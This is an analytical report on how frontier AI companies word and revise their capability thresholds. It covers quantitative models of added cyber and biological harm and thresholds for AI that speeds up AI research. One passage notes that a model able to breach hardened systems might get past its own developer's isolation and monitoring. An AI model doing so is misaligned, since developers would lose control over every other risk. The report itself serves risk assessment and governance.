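A company may find that its new model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon when a competitor has already released a model that can do the same and has hardly any safeguards. The new model then adds little to the danger, since the novice could use the competitor's.

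Under OpenAI's wording the second model is still High, because it is compared with the tools of 2021 rather than last month's. This prevents the drift that Koessler and colleagues warned about, in which each company excuses its model by pointing to other companies' models. It also makes the test slightly artificial, because in a trial with novices, the group without the model should not have AI tools released since 2021, even though any real novice could now use them. The trial then measures what AI as a whole has added since 2021, which is more than this one model adds today.

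Google DeepMind would also find that the model had reached its level, but the competitor's release could affect whether Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk acceptable. When deciding this, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing another model probably adds little risk if those already public are equally capable and have few safeguards. Meta's "uniquely enable" test makes this comparison part of the threshold itself, so the second model may never cross it.

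Anthropic allows the same argument but attaches more conditions to it. It commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what others have already released. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies on such a comparison, the report must also describe what the company knows about competitors' models and safeguards.

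A fixed baseline is the easiest of these approaches for an outsider to check, since it does not depend on the company's view of its rivals. Google DeepMind's approach is more realistic about what a single company can achieve by holding back, but it gives every developer a reason to be less careful as soon as the least careful one has released its model.

### Words on which honest assessors could differ

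The phrase "reasonably hardened" in OpenAI's threshold is the clearest example of ambiguous wording. A model might break into a company's network without help when the software is up to date but nobody is watching for intruders. One assessor might call that network reasonably hardened, because most intruders get in through old flaws that an update would have fixed. Another might disagree, because a well-run company also has staff who notice an attack and respond. Both assessors would be careful and honest, but the threshold does not list the defences that would settle the matter.

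The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" in the Critical threshold is similarly hard to apply. In explaining its rating of Astra, OpenAI described working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. An assessor could fairly count these as many critical systems, since hospitals and banks run the same kinds of software, but a stricter one might want to see attacks on the systems that control a power grid. The threshold also requires the model to work "without human intervention". In its plain-language summary of the finding, OpenAI wrote more loosely that the model can do this "without a person guiding each step". If a person chose the target and restarted the model when it got stuck, the model's performance would still fit the summary but might not meet the threshold.

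Even with trial results, assessors can disagree about whether a model "significantly" helped novices. If 5% of novices complete a task without the model and 10% complete it with the model, their chance of success has doubled, but 90% still fail. With a phrase like "sufficient uplift", assessors must agree both on how much the model helps and on how much help is enough to matter. Anthropic's footnotes on budgets, qualifications and the number of specialists show that a developer can narrow such terms considerably, although Anthropic has no such footnote for "significantly help".

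The companies admit some of this. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to judge whether a developer's arguments are adequate.

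The median framework in the 2025 grading study scored only about 18%, so careless drafting at one or two companies is probably not the main cause of the vague wording. The study graded only the documents, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. It also predates the 2026 versions of the frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### How the wordings move

OpenAI's first framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Version 2 kept only High and Critical, each tied to specific commitments. OpenAI presented this as a simplification. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on LessWrong, concedes that Low and Medium had no practical effect, since nobody objected to releasing a Medium model. But it argues for keeping them because they placed each model on a scale that showed how far it had moved towards danger.

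OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* counted as catastrophic any risk that could kill or severely harm "many individuals". Version 2 changes this to thousands of people, which is easier to apply but excludes an attack that kills several hundred, unless the economic damage is enormous.

Critics of version 2 were more concerned with what a threshold commits OpenAI to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, credits the company with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but calls the result "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. The post argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. This criticism would apply even if the threshold were perfectly worded, because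 the required response would still be vague.

Google DeepMind has added levels, whereas OpenAI has reduced its number. In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). Narrowing a top level leaves more models below it, and in April 2026 the company added tracked levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes the change as a way to start a proportionate response before a model becomes critical. There is a tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for cyberattacks.

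Anthropic has changed its upper weapons threshold more than once. Version 2.1, of March 2025, added a level for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. The current wording, from version 3.3 of 26 May 2026, requires a model to substitute for a leading specialist. It is broader in that a model can now qualify by helping a private team with a few million dollars. But a model that doubled the productivity of a state's existing weapons scientists without being able to replace any of them would have had a good claim to meet the 2025 wording, and would probably not meet the current one.

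Anthropic says it revised the wording in version 3.3 to "better track the threat model of concern". It publishes each new version with a log of changes, and usually a marked-up copy, so anyone can see which words have changed. But it does not explain in the log what was wrong with the old wording. A revision may correct a real mistake, as Anthropic says this one does, or it may change the threshold so that a model about to cross it no longer will, which is the danger *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises. With such a short explanation, a reader cannot easily tell which has happened.

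The larger change came with version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to bringing its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 pairs the thresholds with two lists, one of measures Anthropic plans to take itself and one of measures it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low.

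The rewrite left out a cyber threshold, and the policy does not explain why. Anthropic may think that few cyberattacks would meet the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It points to its usage policy for concerns outside the framework. OpenAI has a reason to include cyber capability regardless of how much damage any single attack would do. A model that can break into well-defended systems may also be able to get past its own developer's isolation and monitoring, which would weaken the developer's control over every other risk. Anthropic covers part of this danger with a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, including inside AI companies. Its thresholds do not cover criminals who use a model to attack other people's systems.

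## Deriving a threshold from an acceptable level of harm

The companies' frameworks name capabilities and the disasters they might lead to, but they show no calculation connecting the two. Koessler and colleagues proposed starting from the harm and working back to the capability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, adapt a procedure for this from industries such as nuclear power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts their paper among the few that the field now builds on.

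The procedure estimates harm from a model's test score. To set a threshold, a regulator or company decides the most harm it will accept, then finds the lowest score at which the estimate exceeds that amount.

### From a test score to an amount of harm

The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Even a coarse classification of cyberattacks gives 560 combinations, so Murray and colleagues mostly keep those that have happened before, look plausible and offer real scope for AI to help the attacker. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones that AI makes possible.

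For each scenario, or pathway, the analyst estimates the number of attempts per year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm per success (h). Multiplying the three gives the expected harm per year. The analyst does this once for a world in which attackers have no useful AI, which is the baseline, and once for a world in which they can use the model. The harm that the model adds is the difference, summed over all pathways:

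added harm = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Most attacks take several steps and fail if any step fails. The chance of success is then the product of the chances for each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing a step once the attacker has completed the earlier ones. If a step has two independent routes, with chances a and b of success, the attacker's chance of completing the step is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two routes with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of 19%.

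Experts review baseline figures taken from crime statistics, incident reports and case studies. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The check was small, but it suggests that an expert in this field can spot a badly wrong number.

Next, the analyst needs a key risk indicator, a test result that stands in for a quantity nobody can observe directly. Murray and colleagues want an indicator to be unsaturated, meaning the best models still score well below the maximum. They also want other researchers to accept it as a sound measure and its tasks to resemble the step in question. Their indicators are benchmarks, which are cheap to run on each new model.

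Experts then connect the indicator to the pathway. For each of about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate the attacker's chance of completing the step if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. They also give the lowest and highest values they find plausible. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and runs the formula on them, which produces a spread of possible harms.

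### An invented example

Suppose criminals want to extort money from a company by encrypting its files. They have to research the company, rent servers, get into an employee's computer, take over an administrator's account and disable the backups. Without AI, their chances of succeeding at these steps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The product is about 0.0146, so roughly 1.5% of attempts succeed. With 1,000 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the baseline harm is about $146 million a year.

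If a model makes the three easy steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success rises to 0.02, about 1.4 times the baseline. If it instead raises only the chance of taking over an administrator's account, from 0.2 to 0.6, the overall chance triples. In general, improving a step that succeeds with probability p can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p.

A test of the three easy steps would therefore be nearly useless for setting this threshold, even if it was easy to write and models made impressive progress on it. The test should cover steps where attackers usually fail now and AI could plausibly help. Murray and colleagues use similar reasoning in their cyber work. To save their experts' time, they don't ask how AI would change a step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time.

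Suppose a regulator will accept at most $200 million a year in added harm. Experts examine five tasks that resemble taking over an administrator's account and estimate the chances in the second column below. The last two columns show the added harm, first if the number of attempts stays at 1,000 and then if more criminals try because of the model.

| Hardest task the model solves | Chance of taking over the account | Added harm with 1,000 attempts | Added harm with 1,500 attempts |
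|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.2 | none | $73 million |
| Task 2 | 0.3 | $73 million | $182 million |
| Task 3 | 0.4 | $146 million | $292 million |
| Task 4 | 0.6 | $292 million | $510 million |
| Task 5 | 0.8 | $437 million | $729 million |

With 1,000 attempts, the capability threshold is the ability to solve task 4, and task 3 could serve as an alert threshold. With 1,500 attempts, a model that can solve task 3 is already over the limit. The threshold therefore depends partly on how many people will try an attack, and a hacking test gives little idea of that.

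### What experts did with real attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them.

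Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part, and they covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller businesses. Even that one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their answers online and revised them. The researchers also had a language model produce estimates for all nine scenarios while playing five different cybersecurity experts.

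The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, but the size of the increase is much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance of success at each step, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which, unlike probabilities, have no natural upper limit. A better hacking test would not have settled most of that disagreement.

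Some results look like errors of method. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing. In two scenarios, the estimated harm fell when attackers used AI. Murray and colleagues suggest this was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead attackers, and partly because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the extreme losses that had raised the baseline average. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

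They publish the numbers anyway so that other experts can say exactly which ones they dispute. Outcomes can also show that a numerical forecast was wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, the modelers have to revise it, whereas a forecast of "significant" uplift is compatible with almost any outcome.

The indicators soon become outdated. The researchers chose Cybench partly because models still had room to improve, and a leading model then scored about 60%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score was about 93% by July 2026 and rejects the benchmark as saturated. A regulator who had tied a threshold to a Cybench task would have needed a new test and another round of expert estimates, which can take up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

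### A billion-dollar limit for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use the same approach to look for minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from victims in 2024, which the researchers treat as a lower bound.

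They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways at five levels of attacker. They then estimate what public access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, would add.

| Attackers | Typical attacks | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | Stealing passwords, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Some skill | Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
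| Organised criminals | Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Highly skilled | Unknown software flaws, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Leading states | Disabling infrastructure, national-scale intrusion | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The appendix shows where each entry comes from. For password theft, the researchers assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts and $10,000 of harm per success. That gives 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion of added harm. They count only the extra attempts, although their general formula also allows existing attackers to improve. If existing attackers' success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, the total added harm from password theft would be $35.2 billion.

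The limit of $1 billion is borrowed from California's Senate Bill 53. That is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so to stay within the limit, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were open to the public. This is a demanding target for safeguards. An auditor checking it would need to know how often criminals pass the identity checks, how often they get around the model's refusals and how easily they can take over a legitimate customer's account.

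By the same calculation, letting anyone download the weights adds $135.8 billion a year, and public access with safety filters adds $39.3 billion. Restricting access to vetted customers lowers the figure to $0.32 billion, well within the limit, and internal use adds almost nothing. The internal figure covers theft and misuse by insiders but not harm that a model causes on its own.

These results depend on inputs that the researchers assumed rather than measured. Only the $500 billion total comes from outside research, and they chose the ten baseline figures to add up to it. They cite no source for their assumptions about how far each kind of access restricts attackers. They acknowledge all this and describe the calculation as an illustration of the method. Varying the baseline alone across its confidence interval could change the 1.5% to anything from about 0.7% to 7%.

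The researchers also compare the $67.9 billion, a year's expected harm from millions of mostly small crimes, with California's billion dollars, which refers to damage from one incident. They acknowledge this and call the billion dollars an order-of-magnitude reference, but the difference could reverse the conclusion. Only two of their ten pathways, both at the level of leading states, have an average harm per success above a billion dollars. With their inputs, AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two kinds a year, or one every 380 years. AI would also add about one successful attack through suppliers every three years, with average damage of $500 million, and some of those could exceed a billion. If harm is measured by single incidents, the model might be close to an acceptable limit or well within it.

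A billion dollars a year is also only 0.2% of the assumed baseline, so almost any tool that criminals widely use would add more harm than that. Extra password theft and email fraud alone would put public access over the limit, even if the researchers had overestimated the number of added attempts thirtyfold. They leave out AI's benefits to defenders, but calculate that if defensive AI cancelled half the harm added by the two least skilled groups, the total would still be about $43 billion.

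The researchers' main indicator is a simulated corporate network in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack. Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, so they use 0.60 as the chance of success for organised criminals. Multiplying the chances for the separate steps instead gives 0.084, about a seventh as much, and they leave the discrepancy unresolved. The choice hardly affects the total estimated harm, because less skilled attackers account for nearly three-quarters of it. The researchers estimate that a model that never finished the exercise would still add about $50 billion in harm, so the calculation yields no test score that would keep the harm from public access below $1 billion.

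Their proposed minimum threshold is crossed when a model completes the whole exercise at least some of the time under fixed conditions. They justify it by noting that no model had done so before 2026, and they say it would stand even if their harm estimates changed. This may be a sensible place for a threshold, but it is based on an observed jump in capability rather than on an acceptable level of harm.

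### Why biology yields no usable line

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring an agent, enhancing it, preparing it for release, releasing it and evading detection. AI helps most where attackers lack information, especially in planning. Acquiring, preparing and releasing an agent depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill. Because the chances of success at each stage are multiplied together, low chances at these harder stages mean that even a large improvement in planning may barely change the chance of a successful attack.

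The researchers warn against taking too much comfort from this. Attackers may have several ways to acquire or release an agent, in which case treating each stage as a single route underestimates their chance of success. Laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools may also turn practical obstacles into problems that software can help solve.

Nobody can fit the formula to past biological attacks, because there have been effectively no sophisticated modern ones. Nobody has measured the chance of completing all the stages, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Analysts of cybercrime, by contrast, can compare their estimates with police reports, insurance claims and surveys of victims. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks does set an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, because a few decades without an attack are compatible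 with a yearly chance of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Experts can still give estimates, but there are too few attacks to test whose estimates are better.

The other obstacle is the lack of a suitable test. Anterola and colleagues looked for one that is unsaturated, independently validated and covers the whole chain, but none of the main candidates meets all three criteria.

| Test | Part of the chain it covers | Why it is not enough |
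|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Planning | Leading models have saturated it |
| Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory knowledge | Enhancing an agent | It covers one stage, and models already score about 52% against roughly 22% for experts |
| Anthropic's uplift trials | Nearly the whole chain | Only Anthropic runs them, and outsiders cannot repeat them |

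The estimates needed to calculate a biological threshold do not exist yet, so Anterola and colleagues can only describe what one should look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at the stages of acquiring, preparing and releasing an agent, and a simulation would combine their answers. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, the chance of a successful attack doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results.

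Even with those estimates, the threshold would not match California's definition of catastrophe. The state's law refers to more than 50 deaths from a single incident, while the researchers chose to focus on mass-casualty attacks because the companies wrote their thresholds for those. An attack that killed several hundred people would be a catastrophe under the law but far smaller than the attacks this threshold is meant to prevent.

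### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Better data could correct every estimate in these calculations, but it wouldn't show that a billion dollars is the right limit. California's law defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not how often one would be tolerable. Anterola and colleagues chose to treat its billion-dollar figure as a yearly limit.

Using expected harm as the measure is already a value judgement. An expected loss of a billion dollars a year could mean 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each, or a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The formula treats these as equal, but many people would consider the second worse because a society can absorb fraud more easily than a disaster from which it may not recover. Koessler and colleagues note that limits on risk tend to reflect the principle of maximising overall welfare, and that other principles, such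 as fairness and individual rights, can support different rules. For instance, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where schools, hospitals or prisons are at risk.

Besides weighing harms against benefits, whoever sets the limit must decide how much safeguards may cost and how cautious to be when estimates are poor. Companies make these choices now. They know their models best, they can revise a limit quickly, and in most places no public body has given them a number to use. But they earn money from a release, while much of the harm would fall on people who are not their customers and whom they have little obligation to consult. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 0% for its process of defining acceptable risk. It found no sign that the developer had asked the public what risk it would accept, sought regulators' views or compared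 its limit with those in other industries.

Koessler and colleagues would rather governments make the decision, because they think that would be more legitimate. A regulator can also apply the same limit to every company, so that none gains an advantage by choosing a lax one. Aviation shows that this can work. American rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 years of flying by one aircraft. But an AI regulator has no failure record comparable to aviation's. A number chosen today would have to rely on estimates as weak as those for cybercrime, often with help from the companies it would bind.

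Public deliberation is one way to set a limit on harm, because neither companies nor regulators have special expertise in how much danger other people should have to live with. A government consults widely or asks a representative group of citizens to study the question and recommend an answer. Koessler and colleagues suggest public consultation as one way to set risk limits and cite a 1983 example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Citizens can judge whether a cure for a disease would justify a slightly higher chance of an epidemic, or whether a rare disaster should count for more than its expected harm, even though they cannot estimate how much a model helps a hacker. The process is slow compared with the pace of new models, but a limit on harm needs revising far less often than a test does.

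These roles can be combined. The public could say which harms and trade-offs it will accept, a regulator could turn that into a limit, and companies could estimate whether their models stay below it, with outsiders checking their work. Even then, a national regulator would be accountable only to its own citizens, while an epidemic or cyberattack could harm people in countries that had no say in the limit.

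## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Companies set limits for models that could help someone use weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also set a limit for models that speed up AI development, although faster research does not hurt anyone directly. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), a country or company could pull so far ahead in technology that the balance of power shifts, and models with dangerous goals could end up doing much of the research themselves. Other dangers from AI would also arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them. Anthropic thinks the stakes could be several times higher than for any other threat it tracks.

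Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for cyberattacks and try to do the same for biological attacks. For AI that speeds up AI research, they instead propose a limit on the pace of AI progress, because nobody has automated AI research before and there is no basis for estimating how likely or how severe the harm would be.

The pace of AI research is harder to measure than a model's skill at a task. A tester can give a model a hacking exercise and have a result within days, but pace can only be judged over months, and it depends on a company's staff, chips and ideas as well as its models. Most of the evidence is also inside the company, including how many chips it uses for experiments, how its researchers spend their time and how good its unreleased models are.

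### What the companies wrote

| Company and version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model brings about a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and this continues "sustainably for several months" |
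| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3. To meet the threshold, developers would have to make a step of that size in about four weeks, which implies that it would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Google DeepMind's threshold, as worded in the previous version of its framework, includes no number.

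Anthropic takes "competitive" to mean within a factor of five, and it counts acceleration as dramatic when three conditions hold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, automated research, as opposed to more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

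### Progress and productivity

Anthropic changed how it applies this threshold in version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026. A footnote in the current version explains what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much compute as the year before and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as multiplying compute by nine. At double the pace, the developer makes two years' progress in one, which multiplies effective compute by 9 × 9, or 81.

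According to the footnote, doubling researchers' productivity is different, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the progress. For example, in a hypothetical 20-day round of research, staff spend ten days writing code and studying results and ten days waiting for experiments to run.

| Staff productivity | Days of staff work | Days of waiting | Total | Pace of research |
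|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Doubled | 5 | 10 | 15 | 1.33 |
| Quadrupled | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

In this example, the pace doubles only if staff work takes no time. To more than double it, the company would need more chips, or an AI that chose experiments well enough to need fewer of them. Anthropic has had to apply the distinction to a real model, Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the document Anthropic published with that model in April, Anthropic judged that a roughly fourfold gain in productivity was not enough to double the pace of progress.

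Version 3.4, of July 2026, changed what counts as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace because good ideas had become harder to find, but AI tools brought it back up. The pace is then twice what it would be without AI, but no faster than before. This would have counted as a doubling under the wording in version 3.2, which Anterola and colleagues quote, because Anthropic then compared the pace only with what it would expect without AI. It doesn't count under version 3.4. The July revision also requires that further acceleration seem "likely", whereas the earlier text required only that it "could" follow.

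Anthropic excludes the case in which a slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling out the help from AI, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which better AI produces still better AI at an increasing pace. In the excluded case, the pace may stay where it is. This reasoning is reasonable but incomplete, since half of all progress in that case already depends on AI. If the slowdown then ended, perhaps because the company obtained many more chips, the pace could jump with no further improvement in the models. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

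In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. Still, he too expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

### Twice the pace for a year, five times for three months

Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up can produce the same amount of extra progress, meaning progress beyond what the old pace would have produced. Research at k times the old pace for m months produces (k − 1) × m months' worth of extra progress.

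| Pace | How long it lasts | Progress, in months at the old pace | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 6 months | 30 months | 24 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 36 months | 24 months |

The first two rows agree whether capability grows by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year, but only if OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold allows twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's. The agreement also assumes that both companies start from the same earlier pace of progress, although OpenAI refers to 2024 and Anthropic, until version 3.0, referred to 2018–2024.

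The two wordings cover different cases even when the totals agree. A company that tripled its pace for a year would gain 24 extra months of progress, twice what either wording requires in the first two rows, but it would never reach five times the old pace. Anterola and colleagues still choose the fivefold figure for a threshold that all companies could share. A model must be more capable to reach it, so the fivefold threshold demands less of developers, and a company that has already accepted a stricter one has no reason to refuse it. Any company could also keep its own stricter threshold.

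### A rule based on the slope between models

Their rule needs a score for each model, and they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many separate benchmarks. Its main advantage is that Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. The pace is the slope between two successive frontier models from the same company:

pace = (new model's score − old model's score) ÷ time between them

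The company has crossed the threshold if this pace is at least five times a baseline pace and the two models are at least three months apart. If it releases models more often than that, the new model is compared with one at least three months older.

Epoch AI puts recent progress on its index at about 15 points a year, or just under four points every three months. Five times that pace is 75 points a year, so a company would cross the threshold by gaining about 19 points in three months.

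Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. Anthropic's previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so they compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November, 134 days earlier. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is about 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, calculated from two older Claude models released about a year apart, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well below the threshold of five. To reach the threshold, Mythos Preview would have needed to score around 175, a gain of about 30 points.

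The scores are approximate because they were read off a chart, and they are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones because Anthropic calculated them from its own choice of benchmarks. The choice of baseline matters more. If the baseline had been below about 8.7 points a year, the same model would have crossed the threshold. A baseline from a longer period could be lower if progress was slower in the early years. Anterola and colleagues want regulators to fix the baseline period in advance, because a baseline that is continually updated to include recent progress would rise along with the pace it is supposed to measure, and a steady acceleration might never show up as a break.

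A ratio of 2.66 is also more than double, so on this baseline Anthropic had exceeded the pace specified in its own threshold for over four months. Whether it had crossed the threshold then depended on how long the faster pace would last and what had caused it.

### Causes and delays

The rule cannot show what caused an improvement, because a model's score is the same whether AI, extra chips or newly hired researchers produced it. Anterola and colleagues suggest two further checks. AI is a more likely cause if models are also improving sharply on tests of AI research, and extra chips are a more likely cause if the company's use of chips jumped at the same time. Companies rarely publish the figures needed for the second check.

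They add that faster progress may deserve a response whatever caused it, since defenders have less time to prepare either way. This is a good argument for acting, but the cause still affects what to expect next. Acceleration from buying chips lasts only as long as the company can keep buying them, whereas AI that speeds up research may help build AI that speeds it up further.

Even the company may struggle to tell the causes apart. *Section 2* of hugobowne's unofficial summary says that in April Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, but attributed this to advances by human researchers. Such an attribution could be wrong. For example, a researcher may have had an idea that worked, while Claude may have run the experiments that ruled out 20 others. If the company looked only at a log of who proposed the idea, it would credit the human, even though the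 team might have taken months longer to find it without Claude.

The rule is also a poor warning because it detects a speedup late. If progress runs at five times the old pace for three months, 15 months' worth has already happened by the time anyone can calculate the slope. The new model contributed to none of it, because it did not exist yet, so the pace may be about to rise again. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because they want a minimum that every company could agree to.

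A company can further delay outsiders from learning whether it has crossed the threshold by holding a model back. Suppose a developer gains 19 points in three months and then waits another three before release. An outsider who knows only the release dates sees a gain of 19 points in six months, about 2.5 times the baseline, and concludes that the developer is far below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues prefer to count from the date when the model first became available inside the company, and they say that outside audits may be necessary to establish that date.

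Anthropic's wording avoids some of the delay because the company can act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen. But the decision then depends on the company's own forecast. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would help with both problems, but version 3.4 doesn't include any.

### The February survey and METR's review

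In its February report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had not crossed the threshold, and rated the risk from automated research very low. The tests provided little support for that conclusion. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research tasks. On another set, Anthropic had said that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic's graphs showed models improving at a fairly steady pace over the previous year, but the company had low confidence in the graphs.

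The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether, with three months of work on the surrounding software, the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. A later Anthropic footnote distinguishes doubled productivity from doubled progress.

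Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and some other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion about Opus 4.6 but finds that the report's evidence does not establish it.

One problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague, they would all have ticked that box, giving the same unanimous result, even though a 40% chance is not a very low risk. METR recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

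The survey may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. It told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier trials with software developers had shown that this is difficult.

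Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted only those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, then removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

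Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR's most important objection, which would stand even if the survey had been perfect, is that progress could become far faster without full automation. For example, AI might do all the programming, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction. A survey about replacing junior researchers does not address that possibility well. METR suggests tracking how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on each input to research, which could give earlier warning.

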